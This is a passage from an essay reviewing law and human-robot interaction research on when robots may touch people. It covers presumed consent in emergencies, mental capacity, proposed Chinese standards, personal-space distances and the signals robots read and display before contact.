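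Consent also has limits. Sarathy and colleagues cite Massachusetts cases in which consent was no defense to a charge of battery with a dangerous weapon. Even if a patient asks a massage robot to press as hard as it can, it is still not acceptable for the robot to injure them.

### Stillness, politeness and signatures

Sarathy and colleagues adapt one of their examples from *O'Brien v Cunard Steamship Co.*, an 1891 Massachusetts case. Mary O'Brien, a passenger on a ship, joined a line of women waiting for the ship's surgeon to vaccinate them. She told him she had already been vaccinated, but she held up her arm and he vaccinated her. She sued and lost. The court reasoned that the surgeon could judge her consent only by her behavior, whatever she privately felt.

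O'Brien had at least raised her arm, but the patient in the hospital bed has only stayed still. Staying still is weak evidence of consent unless the patient knows what is about to happen, can move away, and expects the robot to stop if they do. Someone who is dozing doesn't know what is coming, and someone with a paralyzed arm can't pull it back. The students who kept their hands still for NAO thought that moving would spoil a measurement.

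A polite "yes" is better evidence of consent than stillness, but it can also mislead. Consent has to be voluntary, and a patient may agree because refusing seems rude or because they expect to wait an hour for a nurse if they turn the robot away. Nobody has threatened them, so a court would probably not find duress. Still, their "yes" is stronger evidence of consent if the hospital has enough staff for a nurse to come reasonably soon when they say "no".

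A signed form shows only that a patient agreed on the day they signed it, and a patient who had never met the robot may have had little idea what they were agreeing to. Haklidir mentions research on a similar problem in factories, the "illusion of informed consent", where workers may formally accept working beside robots without understanding the implications. Consent forms also tend to be about data. Lintvedt, whom Haklidir cites, found that treating informed consent as a matter of data privacy obscures the separate problems that come from a robot having a body. For example, a patient may not mind a camera in the room but still not want the robot's hand on their arm.

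### When there is no time to ask

If the patient is sliding off the mattress, there is no time to ask for consent. The Restatement allows someone to act without consent if acting before there is a chance to ask is, or appears to be, necessary to prevent harm, and if they have no reason to think the other person would refuse. Sarathy and colleagues treat such cases as presumed consent. In their example, a child chases a ball into traffic and a bystander pushes the child clear. The bystander is not liable, even though the child's arm breaks.

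The argument for letting a robot do the same has five premises:

1. The patient will probably be badly hurt within seconds unless something stops the fall.
2. No answer could arrive in time.
3. Almost anyone would want the robot to catch them, and nothing suggests that this patient is an exception.
4. The robot can catch the patient without doing more harm than the fall would.
5. When all this is true, acting on what the patient would want respects them more than waiting does.

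It follows that the robot may catch the patient without asking.

The fifth premise is philosophical, and a critic could object that presumed consent isn't consent, only someone else's judgment about what is good for the patient. Sarathy and colleagues share some of this worry and ask whether presuming consent takes away a person's right to decide. But if the robot held back during a fall, the patient wouldn't get to decide either, because they would be on the floor before they could. The premise seems right when the guess about what the patient wants is close to certain. It doesn't help justify a comforting pat, because there is time to ask and more than a third of the people Cody tried to comfort would rather it had left them alone.

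The third premise fails if the patient has already refused. In *Malette v Shulman*, a 1990 Ontario case, a doctor gave blood to an unconscious woman carrying a card on which she refused transfusions on religious grounds. The court found the doctor liable for battery, although the transfusion may well have saved her life. A patient who tells staff that the robot must never touch them is probably not thinking about falls, so the staff should ask about falls specifically.

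The fourth premise is an engineering claim that someone has to test. If a robot is likely to topple onto the patient, it should sound an alarm instead of touching them. A robot should also give way to a nurse who is within reach. In *Re F*, a 1989 House of Lords decision, Goff reasoned that necessity does not justify stepping in when someone more suitable is available and willing to act.

A robot is most likely to go wrong on the first premise. A patient leaning out of bed may be falling or may be looking for their slippers. Suppose a patient leans out harmlessly 200 times for every real fall, and the robot's software mistakes 1% of these harmless movements for falls. Even if the robot catches every real fall, two of every three people it grabs will have been in no danger. *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (刘, 2026) quotes Gong Ke, a member of a Chinese national committee on AI ethics, on why such errors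 matter more in robots. Software can sometimes undo a misjudgment, but a robot may turn it into a physical act that nobody can reverse.

This objection doesn't defeat the argument for presuming consent when someone falls. An unnecessary grip may frighten or bruise someone, but a missed fall can break a hip, so it could be right for the robot to grip three people when only one of them would have fallen. The objection does show why the list of emergencies has to be short. The robot can touch someone without asking in an emergency, so if designers counted visible distress as one, it could hug anyone who cried. Sarathy and colleagues raise the possibility of limiting presumed consent to a few specifically designed behaviors, which seems sensible. The permission should also end with the danger, so the robot has to let go or ask once the patient is steady.

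### People who cannot answer for themselves

Most touches, including nearly all affective ones, can wait until a sleeping patient wakes and can answer. Some care has to happen at night, such as turning a patient to prevent pressure sores, and the robot can ask permission for that in the evening. Since a sleeping patient can't withdraw permission, the robot should do only what the patient agreed to and stop if they wake and seem confused.

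Dementia raises a different problem, because waiting may not help. Sarathy and colleagues write that the law deems children, "the mentally disordered" and intoxicated people to lack the capacity to consent. That is too broad for at least some legal systems. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a diagnosis alone does not show that someone lacks capacity. People are presumed to have it, and they lack it for a particular decision only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. Someone may therefore be unable to manage their savings but able to decide whether they want their arm washed.

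The Act also requires carers to take all practicable steps to help the patient decide before concluding that the patient can't. A robot could help by showing the patient the cloth, using a short sentence or coming back at a time of day when the patient is more alert. If the patient still can't decide, carers must act in the patient's best interests and consider whether something less restrictive would work. They must also consider the patient's wishes and feelings, so pulling an arm away still matters when the patient lacks capacity.

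The Act protects a person who reasonably believes that the patient lacks capacity and that the care is in the patient's best interests. A robot's software probably could not hold such a belief in the legal sense. A human carer should make both judgments and decide whether the robot is suitable for the task. The robot can then wash the patient, but it should stop and call the carer if the patient resists.

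Haklidir's proposal classes physical contact with a vulnerable person as irreversible, along with surgical incisions, and requires fresh human consent for every irreversible action, whatever the risk score. This is a reasonable safeguard for patients who can answer. Taken literally, though, it could leave a patient with advanced dementia unwashed unless someone else can consent for them, and it would require the robot to ask a falling patient for permission before catching them.

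Parents can usually consent to care for a young child, and older children may understand enough to decide some matters themselves. A parent's permission may justify a robot cleaning a grazed knee while the child protests. It is much harder to see how it could justify an unwanted hug, because the hug is meant to please the child.

Relatives of adults often have less authority than they assume. A daughter may tell a care robot that her mother loves hugs, which is useful evidence about the mother, but the daughter can't consent for her if the mother can decide for herself. If the mother can't decide, being next of kin does not by itself give the daughter that power in England and Wales. The daughter would need a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, granted by her mother while she still had capacity, or an appointment by the court. A robot that accepted permission from whichever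 relative was in the room would often rely on someone with no right to give it.

### China's proposed rule on intimate contact

On 2 December 2026, China took a first step towards legally requiring consent to some kinds of robot touch. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced plans for nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethical design. 周 and 张 report that users would have to actively confirm intimate physical interaction, and that robots would have to remind people that they are robots whenever they are switched on. The robots would also need a one-touch way to turn off their emotional mode.

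The plan is at an earlier stage than some reports suggest. The ministry's notice, 工业和信息化部's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites comments from 3 to 9 December on projects that are still seeking approval. Langley (2026), in *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots*, refers to "draft rules", perhaps because the notice labels the plan listing those projects a draft, and dates their release to 2 November, a month too early. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, more accurately describes a proposed standard. If the project goes ahead, its drafters must still settle the text, so the requirement could change or disappear.

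Active confirmation seems to mean express consent, or at least a deliberate gesture, so a robot could not rely on a patient's silence. The rule would be fairly easy to follow if "intimate" touch covers only hugs and stroking, but if it also covers washing, there would need to be an exception for people who can't confirm anything. "User" is unclear too. In a hospital, the user might be the patient or the nurse who instructs the robot, and a nurse's confirmation is no substitute for the patient's. Sarathy and colleagues prefer the word "interactants" because robots also deal with people who are not their users.

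Even so, the proposal addresses something European law largely leaves out. Haklidir examined four EU laws and found that the most developed rules on consent, in the General Data Protection Regulation, were written for data processing. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess the hazards of people and robots sharing a space, but it does not require a robot to check that those people have consented to what it does.

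China's Ministry of Science and Technology published separate guidelines on robot research on 30 November. According to 谷 (2026) in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引*, they are a reference for research institutions and researchers, so they are weaker than a mandatory standard. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that robots should carry clear markers showing what they are, and that people must be able to suspend or stop them. Gao Xuesong, one of the experts 刘 interviewed, explained that people can decide how to interact with a robot only if they first know that it is one. They also need to know this to decide whether to let it touch them.

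The guidelines place informed consent under the same heading as data compliance, which suggests that this consent is mainly about information. Other provisions may matter more for touch. *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (温, 2026) describes a requirement that highly autonomous robots have set points at which a human must confirm a decision. Research on robots for children, older people and disabled people should include a special risk assessment and guard against emotional manipulation. Developers of robots for long-term companionship should give people a way to end the relationship, and must not train the robots to increase people's attachment. A robot that hugged people to keep them talking would seem to break the rule on attachment even if they had agreed to each hug.

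### Permission given in advance

Sarathy and colleagues accept that an elder-care robot should not need approval for every movement, because constant asking would be burdensome and could damage the interaction.

The natural reply is standing permission. The patient and a nurse could agree once that the robot may wash the patient's hands and forearms each morning, and the robot could store the limits in a record like Haklidir's. Each day it would announce the wash, wait a moment, and begin unless the patient refused. People often make similar arrangements with human carers, and for routine instrumental touch this seems to meet the objection.

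Advance consent works less well when the patient has no experience of the robot. Someone who agrees to a month of robot washes may find the first one horrible, and then has to speak up to change an arrangement that everyone else considers settled. It would help to give the patient a trial wash and then ask again. An expiry date on the consent would also help, because staff would have to ask again even if the patient hadn't complained.

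Consent to comforting touch is harder to give in advance. A patient might allow the robot to hold their hand when they are upset, but the robot would still have to judge when they are upset and whether they want company then. People who are upset often want to be alone. This permission shows only that the patient doesn't object to the idea, so the robot should still hold out its hand and wait for the patient to take it.

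Standing permission is least reliable when the person can't remember giving it. A patient with dementia may have competently agreed to morning washes on Monday, then on Thursday see a machine they don't recognize reaching for their arm. The recorded permission would be valid, but it wouldn't reassure the patient, who may not know they can withdraw it. The robot should treat any sign of fear or resistance as a refusal and call a carer.

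Strangers can't give a robot standing permission to touch them. A robot in a shop or theme park may meet hundreds of people a day and have no information about any of them. To shake hands with a visitor, it can at most hold out its hand and let the visitor decide whether to take it.

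## Personal space and the parts of the body that may be touched

A visitor to a theme park can't give a robot standing permission to touch them, but a depth camera can easily measure how far away they are. A visitor who walks right up to the robot may not welcome a pat on the shoulder, though a designer might infer that they would because people generally let friends come closer than strangers.

### Hall's distance zones

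Personal space is the region around a person's body that others may enter only under certain conditions. The American anthropologist Edward T. Hall named its study proxemics and described four zones in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966). The table gives the limits that *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026) attributes to Hall. The descriptions follow the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

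| Zone | Distance | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0 to 0.45 m | Interactions that involve touching |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | Talking with family or friends |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m | Talking with acquaintances or strangers |
| Public | More than 3.6 m | Speaking to a group |

The limits are less exact than they look. Hall worked in feet and inches, so 0.45 m and 3.6 m are conversions of 18 inches and 12 feet. He studied mainly middle-class adults from the north-eastern United States and warned against applying the figures to everyone.

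The zones describe where people tend to stand when they are free to choose. *Keeping social distance in a classroom while interacting via a telepresence robot* explains that, according to Hall, the distance depends on people's relationship, emotional state and activity, and that they settle on it without thinking. A robot that used the zones to judge consent would have to work backward from the distance to the relationship.

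That inference is weak even between people. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* reports on 614 people in Croatia who marked on a drawing how near someone could come before they felt uncomfortable. The averages were 109 cm for a stranger, 90 cm for an acquaintance and 76 cm for someone close to them, but answers varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 cm. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, about one person in eight would let a stranger come as near as the average person would let a close friend or relative.

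Hall's zones also don't account for where the hands are. A nurse whose body is 60 cm from a patient's is in the personal zone but can easily have a hand on the patient's arm. *SRL Proxemics* (2026) discusses an extreme case, extra robotic limbs that a person wears. These are always close to the wearer, so the distance between robot and body doesn't adequately measure how near they are.

### How far people keep from robots

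Researchers usually measure comfortable distance by having a robot approach someone until the person tells it to stop, or by asking the person to walk up to the robot. Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, used both methods with 30 people, some of whom had experience with robots. The robot sometimes moved by itself and sometimes had a remote operator. Its head pointed at the person's face in some trials and at their legs in others.

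Average distances in that experiment ranged from 25 to 52 cm, so many people let the robot into Hall's intimate zone. People who had owned pets or worked with robots kept less distance, while those with negative attitudes toward robots wanted more distance when the robot approached them. When the robot's head pointed at their face, women wanted more distance and men wanted less.

In a 2011 laboratory experiment, a humanoid robot called Wakamaru behaved in a likeable or dislikeable way and either met people's eyes or looked away. Participants who disliked the robot stood further away when it looked at them more, while those who liked it kept the same distance either way. This is a problem for care robots, which have to watch a patient's face for signs of discomfort, because their gaze may itself cause discomfort in patients who dislike them.

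A robot's speed also affects how much distance people want from it. *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) summarizes an experiment in which Care-O-bot 3, a service robot, approached 30 people aged 20 to 75 at between 0.25 and 0.75 m/s. The participants wanted more distance when it moved faster and less after it had approached them several times. They also tended to want more when they were lying down, which is a reason for extra care at a bedside. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues found that pedestrians in public spaces also left more room around faster robots.

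Evidence on how the direction of approach affects personal space is mixed. According to *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction*, people like to keep about 1 m from another person, whether that person is in front, beside or behind. Participants in *Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation* (2025) wanted more distance from a robot when it approached from the front. Yet Sarathy and colleagues cite research in which people generally preferred robots to approach from the front. These two findings about robots are compatible if people want to see the robot coming and also want it to stop farther away.

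Many of these effects may not be reliable. In *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) combined 27 studies, some of whose data they had to estimate from figures or request by email. According to Wojcikiewicz and colleagues, this meta-analysis found that gender, the broad type of robot and whether the person or the robot approached all had small or inconsistent effects. A difference between men and women in a sample of 30 is therefore a poor basis for programming a robot.

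The effect of a robot's height is also uncertain. One team compared the small NAO with the much larger PR2 and found that height affected how far away people stayed. In *SensHRPS*, Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) tested Ameca, a 187 cm humanoid. Nineteen seated people chatted with it for three minutes at each of four distances. Their average comfort on a ten-point scale was 8.3 at 2 m and 7.6 at 0.5 m. Distance had a significant effect overall, but no two distances differed significantly after correction for multiple tests.

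All participants started 2 m from Ameca and moved closer, so they were getting used to the robot as the distance shrank, which may have hidden some discomfort. At least one person gave a rating below 3 at every distance. Ameca stood in one place, and sitting near a stationary robot is quite different from having one walk up with its arms out.

Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, studied that second situation, though with a child-sized humanoid 118 cm tall. It walked towards 41 seated people at 0.4 m/s, and they clicked a mouse to stop it when it was as close as they found comfortable. Its arms either hung down or reached 25, 35 or 45 cm in front of its chest. On average, people stopped it at 62 to 66 cm when its arms were down and at about 98 cm when they were fully extended. These distances run from the robot's centre to the centre of the chair, so the visible gaps were smaller.

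People kept 31 to 36 cm farther away when the robot held out its arms, which reached 45 cm. Its hands were therefore 9 to 14 cm closer to them than its chest had been with its arms down. People may have allowed for most of the arms' length but not all of it. Gao and colleagues caution that the experiment can't show whether people were judging the distance to the hands, the chest or the whole robot.

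An average stopping distance is too close for many people. To stay outside 80% of the recorded stopping distances, the robot would have had to stop 88 cm away with its arms down and 147 cm away with them extended. Gao and colleagues suggest that a robot could lower its arms to come closer. That helps if the robot is only going to talk, but to touch someone it eventually has to extend an arm.

They also found that people stopped the robot at similar distances in a room 2.5 m wide and in one twice as wide, but felt slightly less comfortable in the narrower room.

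### The last few centimetres

Most of these experiments measure how close a robot's body may come. Shiomi, Shatani and Minato (2018) instead studied the approach of a hand that is about to touch someone, first in people and then with ERICA, an android built to look like a woman.

The researchers recruited 40 pairs of people. One person sat looking at a mark straight ahead while the other stood about a metre away and slowly reached for the seated person's face from various angles. The seated person clicked a mouse when they wanted the hand to stop, and the other person froze at the click. Two depth cameras tracked the hand and head. The researchers subtracted the length of the hand and a typical face size to get the gap between hand and face, and collected 11,699 measurements.

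The average gap was 20 cm, with a standard deviation of 8.5 cm between people. The gap did not differ significantly between approaches from the left and right, or from above and below. People wanted about 23 cm when the other person was of the opposite sex and about 17 cm when they were of the same sex, but this difference was not quite significant. Practice had little effect, as the last ten approaches stopped only 2 cm closer than the first ten.

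Because direction and gender had no clear effect, the researchers turned these results into a model with a single threshold. If a hand came within 20 cm of ERICA's face, the robot looked at the person.

In a test of the model, 30 people reached for the robot ERICA's face 18 times in each of three conditions. ERICA reacted when the hand was 45 cm away (the edge of Hall's intimate zone), when it was 20 cm away, or only after the person had touched its nose. Participants rated the 20 cm reaction as the most humanlike and natural, and it gave them the best impression of the robot. The 45 cm reaction came second on all three measures.

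In this test the person reached for the robot, so it shows how people expect an android to react to a hand, not how near a robot's hand may come to a person. The measurements from the 40 pairs are more relevant to that distance, but they concern human hands and faces. People might want a robot's hand to stop farther away because they find it harder to predict than a human hand, and they might let any hand come closer to their forearm than to their eyes.

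Even so, the figures are useful for a robot that has to wipe a patient's face. Since the average is 20 cm, roughly half of people would want the hand to stop farther away than that. If the distances follow a bell curve, about one in 20 would want it to stop more than 34 cm away. The robot could therefore pause about 35 cm from the face, say what it is about to do and continue only if the patient agrees. At 10 cm per second, the rest of the movement would take three and a half seconds, which gives most patients time to turn away.

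### Where people let others touch them

Permission to touch also depends on the part of the body. In 2015, Suvilehto and colleagues mapped where 1,368 people in Finland, France, Italy, Russia and the United Kingdom would allow touch. According to *Heterosexual, gay, and lesbian people's reactivity to virtual caresses*, participants colored in the areas of a drawn body where they would let a particular person touch them, and repeated this for people ranging from their partner to a stranger. The researchers then combined the drawings into maps.

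People allowed a partner to touch them almost anywhere and a stranger to touch little more than their hands. *Cross-cultural similarity in relationship-specific social touching*, a later paper by the team, describes the emotional bond between two people as the best predictor of social contact between them.

A robot could store such a map, but it would be unclear whether to use the one for touch by strangers or by someone closer. A robot that washes a patient every morning is more familiar than a stranger, but the patient may feel no bond with it. The map for strangers is the safer starting point for affective touch, and it limits the robot to touching the person's hands. The maps are much less useful for instrumental touch, because nurses are often strangers to their patients and still have to wash their whole bodies.

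Ebersole and Hess's scheme for healthcare, summarized in *Touch, communication and affect*, divides the body into a social zone (hands, arms, shoulders and back), a consent zone (mouth, wrists and feet), a vulnerable zone (face, neck and the front of the body) and an intimate zone (the genitals). The names could mislead a designer into thinking that touch in the social zone needs no consent. The borders can't be taken literally either, because a robot washing an arm from elbow to fingertips crosses the consent zone at the wrist, and patients wouldn't want it to stop there and ask again. The scheme is more useful for deciding how clear the permission has to be than where the robot must ask for it.

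Researchers in Germany tested touch on different parts of the body with the humanoid robot Pepper and 21 adults, in a university library where Pepper works as an assistant. Each person touched Pepper's hand and buttocks, pointed at both, and let Pepper touch their hand. Pepper also asked whether it could touch their buttocks but never did, partly because the team couldn't program it to do so safely for people of different shapes and heights.

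Fifteen people chose Pepper's touch on their hand as the friendliest part of the session. When Pepper asked to touch their buttocks, 17 said yes and four were unsure how to answer. Yet eight people chose that question as the least comfortable part, making it the most common answer. Some may have agreed out of politeness or curiosity, and four had trouble understanding what Pepper said. If a person readily agrees to a touch that most people would allow only from a partner, the robot should check that the person has understood.

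The skin conductance measurements are harder to interpret. Responses peaked sooner when Pepper took the active part than when people touched it (after 1.3 seconds rather than 1.9), and the researchers suggest that people were alert because they couldn't predict its movements. But the peaks were higher when people touched Pepper, and average responses didn't differ significantly between any of the conditions. The team calculated that it would have needed 42 people to detect a moderate effect. The evidence on body parts is weaker still, because it compares a real touch on the hand with a question about the buttocks.

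### Standing close without inviting touch

Standing close to someone does not imply permission to touch them, and a crowded lift is the most obvious example. Strangers there stand well inside Hall's intimate zone because they have nowhere else to stand, but almost none of them would welcome a hand on the arm.

Crowds have a similar effect outdoors. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues analyzed recordings of robots among pedestrians in Europe, North America and Asia. When there was plenty of room, people left about 23 cm more space around a moving robot than around each other. In denser crowds the difference shrank to about 5 cm, presumably because people had less room to avoid the robot, not because they liked it any better.

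The custom that excuses jostling in a busy street may also cover an occasional bump in a crowded restaurant, an example from Sarathy and colleagues. It doesn't cover a pat on the back, so a robot can't infer whether it may touch someone on purpose from having brushed against them in a corridor.

When a patient is in a hospital bed, being close to the robot is no evidence that the patient consents to touch. If the robot's hand is 10 cm above the patient's forearm, the robot moved it there. The patient didn't approach the robot and often can't move away from it.

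A person's approach is better evidence of comfort when they could have kept their distance. A visitor who crosses an empty hall and stops half a metre from a robot is probably comfortable there. They may well want something, but it could be to talk, take a photograph or look more closely at the robot's hands. They have also accepted that distance only with the robot in its current posture. People in Gao and colleagues' experiment would typically have let the robot come within 66 cm with its arms down, but wanted it about 30 cm further away when its arms were out. If the robot raises an arm to pat the visitor, they may no longer be comfortable at half a metre.

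When a person approaches a robot freely, the robot may infer that it can speak, and perhaps that it can hold out a hand low down and wait, but not that it may make contact itself.

The distance a person keeps from a robot is better evidence against consent to touch than for it. If someone steps back as the robot comes closer, the robot should stop, whatever the average person would accept. Staying still is only weak evidence of consent.

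### How relationship and culture change the inference

People often let a robot come closer once they know it, as Care-O-bot's repeated approaches suggest. A patient who lets a care robot come closer may have come to trust it, or may have stopped bothering to object. In either case, the robot still needs separate evidence that the patient wants it to hold their hand.

Culture also affects distance, but in ways that are hard to turn into rules. Earlier research suggests that people from Mediterranean countries generally stand closer together than people from Asian countries. In *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation*, Iandolo, López de la Nieta and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they showed 305 students in Spain, Italy and Japan a series of approaching figures, including a robot, on a computer screen. The Japanese students tolerated more closeness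 than the others.

The researchers warn that norms for meeting in person may not carry over to a screen. The groups also differed in other ways, including in gender, as 70% of the Japanese students were men, compared with 31% of the Italians. But a robot programmed with the usual generalization would have been wrong about these students, at least on this task. Even a correct average for a country is weak evidence about one patient from it.

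The link between emotional bonds and permitted touch may be more widely shared. When Suvilehto's team compared Japan with the United Kingdom, people in both countries allowed touch over more of the body when they felt emotionally closer to the person touching them. A robot on a ward with patients from many countries should therefore not guess a patient's preferences from their nationality. It can stop far enough away to suit nearly everyone, and come closer when the patient asks it to.

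## How people and robots signal before contact

A patient who wants the robot to come closer has to let it know, and the robot should let the patient know what it will do when it arrives. People signal by speaking, holding out a hand or leaning away. A robot can speak, look at the arm it is about to wash, or reach for it slowly enough that the patient has time to object.

### Reading a person's signals

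A robot can detect many of the signals people give before a touch, but all of them can mean other things as well.

| Signal | How a robot can detect it | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken yes or no | Microphones and speech recognition | A polite yes, or an answer to someone else in the room |
| Outstretched hand | A camera tracks the arm, the hand and nearby objects | Passing or reaching for an object, pointing, or fending the robot off |
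| Open arms | A camera tracks both arms | Stretching, shrugging, or greeting someone behind the robot |
| Leaning in or walking up | A depth camera measures the shrinking distance | Trying to hear, or wanting a closer look |
| Turning away | A camera tracks the head and shoulders | Presenting the back for washing, or looking at a visitor |
| Stiffening | Force sensors feel the body resist, once contact has begun | Pain, cold, or bracing to keep balance |
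| Withdrawing | A camera before contact, force sensors during it | An itch, or making room for the robot |

A spoken answer is usually the clearest signal, if the robot asked a clear question and can distinguish the patient's voice from the television and from voices at the next bed. The robot can guard against mishearing by repeating what it heard ("You'd like me to wash your arm") before it moves.

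Software can recognize an outstretched hand on camera fairly well when the hand is holding something. *Gesture Recognition for Initiating Human-to-Robot Handovers* (2020) describes software that detects when a person wants to give a robot an object. It was right 90.6% of the time when it used the person's pose relative to the object, compared with 89.4% for a general image classifier and 83.3% for one given only a simplified drawing of the person's skeleton. The 90.6% figure may not apply to handshakes, because a hand held out for a handshake looks similar but is usually empty, which removes a useful clue.

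Nearby objects can also help a robot recognise that a gesture is not an invitation to touch. The humanoid in *RHINO* (2025) infers what a person wants mainly from their body movements, the position of their hands and where objects are in relation to them. If a patient turns a forearm upwards with a glass of water just beyond their fingers, a robot that takes account of the glass is less likely to start washing the arm.

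Software that recognizes hugs often detects a hug already in progress, which is too late to help a robot decide whether to start one. *Multimodal Dataset of Human-Robot Hugging Interaction* (2019) mentions a 37 cm humanoid that classified 13 full-body gestures, including hugs, with 77% average accuracy. The robot used inertial sensors, which measure its own movement, so a person had to pick it up or take hold of it before it could recognize a gesture.

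*Learning Whole-Body Human-Humanoid Interaction from Human-Human Demonstrations* (2026) gives an explicit rule for deciding whether a hug has taken place. If *h*<sub>L</sub> and *h*<sub>R</sub> are the positions of the person's hands and *p* is the position of the robot's torso, the software counts a two-armed hug when three conditions hold for enough consecutive video frames:

- ‖*h*<sub>L</sub> − *h*<sub>R</sub>‖ < τ<sub>hand</sub> (the hands are close together)
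- ‖*h*<sub>L</sub> − *p*‖ < τ<sub>body</sub> (the left hand is near the robot)
- ‖*h*<sub>R</sub> − *p*‖ < τ<sub>body</sub> (the right hand is near the robot)

Separate rules cover one-armed and shoulder embraces. This scoring method is sensible for a hug that both sides wanted, but it measures only geometry. Someone who put both hands on the robot's chest to push it away could meet all three conditions. A robot that learned from such scores might treat the push as a success.

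### How HuggieBot recognizes an invitation

The most detailed work on invitations concerns HuggieBot, a series of hugging robots from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and ETH Zürich. *The Six Hug Commandments* (Block, Christen and colleagues, 2021) introduced HuggieBot 2.0, which is about as tall as an adult and has padded arms, a heated inflatable torso and a screen for a face. When its depth camera detected that a person was approaching and less than 2.45 m away, the robot asked, "Can I have a hug, please?" and closed its arms.

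The question came too late to matter because the robot had already taken the person's approach as consent. The team set the boundary between Hall's social and personal zones at 2.45 m, but Hall put it at 1.2 m. A visitor who walked over to read a sign on the robot's chest would have triggered a hug from about twice Hall's distance.

*In the Arms of a Robot* (Block, Seifi and colleagues, 2022) describes a better procedure. HuggieBot 3.0 opens its arms, asks for a hug and waits for as long as the person likes. It closes its arms only when the person walks towards it. Because the person approaches after being asked, the approach is much better evidence that they want this particular touch. All sixteen people who tried the procedure, after watching a short video, managed to start a hug. They rated it 6.9 out of 10 for naturalness on average.

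Human hugs leave much less time for signals than hugs from the robot HuggieBot, whose arms take several seconds to close. *Multimodal Dataset of Human-Robot Hugging Interaction* cites research by Jindai and colleagues, who found that people greet each other as soon as they approach and begin moving their hands within about 0.4 seconds. Some people found the wait for HuggieBot's arms awkward, but it also gives them time to step back.

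HuggieBot 3.0 still doesn't recognize spoken answers to its question, so a person who said "No, thanks" and then walked forward to get past the robot could be hugged anyway. Speech recognition would help, as long as a spoken "no" overrode whatever the camera detected.

Neither experiment shows how often HuggieBot would hug someone who didn't want it. Block and colleagues advertised the 2.0 experiment as a study of a hugging robot, and none of the 32 participants refused a hug. In the 3.0 experiment, more than 80% of participants said they enjoyed receiving hugs. The robot works for willing people, but measuring false invitations would require people who approach it for other reasons, as they would in a shop or care home.

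### Reluctance and facial expression

The accuracy figures above are all for friendly gestures. Turning away, stiffening and pulling back matter more for avoiding an unwanted touch, but they can be small, and a blanket may hide them.

A robot may also miss a person's signals because of where its sensors are placed. Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, had a robot walk beside older adults and measured the distance between them with a laser scanner 22 cm above the floor. The scanner tracked people's legs, so it would have registered someone stepping away but not someone leaning back without moving their feet.

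Leven and colleagues planned to analyze participants' facial expressions and set up two cameras in a hospital corridor to record them. They had to abandon the data because the lighting varied, the cameras were too far away and people looked down as they walked. The programs they tried often assigned the wrong emotion to a frame. Conditions would probably be worse in a ward at night. Most patients would also look down at the robot's hand on their arm, which would hide part of their face.

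Even with better cameras and software that identified emotions correctly, the robot would still have to infer whether the person wanted to be touched. A patient may smile out of politeness, embarrassment or surprise, as some of the students NAO patted may have done. A patient who grimaces may be in pain and want the robot to steady them. Some conditions, such as Parkinson's disease, reduce facial movement, so the robot may learn nothing from a blank face.

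A robot still has good reason to pause and ask when a person frowns or looks afraid, but a smile alone isn't enough reason to initiate touch.

### What the robot can show before it touches

A patient can refuse a touch only if they know it is coming. The simplest way for a robot to tell them is to speak, although experiments on spoken warnings have had conflicting results, partly because a sudden voice can startle people. The robot also has to say what touch it intends, so that the patient knows what they can refuse.

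Gaze is less disruptive than speech, but the most informative gaze may not be the most reassuring. In *How Do Communication Cues Change Impressions of Human-Robot Touch Interaction?*, Hirano, Shiomi and colleagues tested two kinds of gaze with the robot Pepper and 28 people. Pepper either looked at the person's face throughout or looked from the face to the hand and back. People found the touch more comfortable when Pepper kept looking at their face. This was surprising because people receiving an object from a robot prefer it to look at the object first.

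The setup may explain the result. Before touching people, Pepper asked them to put a hand on a stand, so they already knew where the touch would be. A glance at the hand added no information and broke eye contact. A glance might be more useful to a patient in bed who doesn't know which arm the robot is reaching for. The experiment is therefore better evidence for keeping eye contact when both sides know what will happen than when they don't.

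A slow, visible reach gives people more time, though they may need most of it to work out where the hand is going. In *Mirror Skin*, Wagmann, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a display designed to make the hand's target clearer. The robot's skin acts as a screen. If the robot is about to touch someone's forearm with its right hand, that hand shows a live mirror image of the forearm. A small portrait of the robot or the person shows which of them should make the contact.

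Seven experts in robotics and design tried different versions in virtual reality. They thought a plain mirror image was ambiguous, so the team outlined the target body part and removed the background. The experts also supported an attention cue, since people might otherwise miss an image on something as small as a fingertip. In the final version, a blue cue travels from the robot's chest to the display.

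Twelve other people, aged 22 to 31, then each completed 72 trials with a virtual humanoid robot. In each trial, they had to work out which body parts would meet, and whether the robot was about to touch them or was inviting them to touch it. They pressed a button as soon as they knew, which hid the signals and stopped the timer, and then gave their answer. In the comparison condition, the robot moved its arm and looked at the relevant part of the person's body.

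| What the robot used | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture and gaze | 81.9% | 5.12 s |
| Mirror Skin, before any movement | 96.9% | 2.29 s |
| Mirror Skin, during the movement | 94.1% | 2.93 s |

Mirror Skin was significantly more accurate and faster than gesture and gaze. That speed could give people much more time to object to a touch. Cody took about seven seconds to reach a person's arm, so someone who worked out where the hand was going after 2.3 seconds would have almost five seconds left, while someone who needed 5.1 seconds would have less than two. The comparison is rough because the robots and tasks were different.

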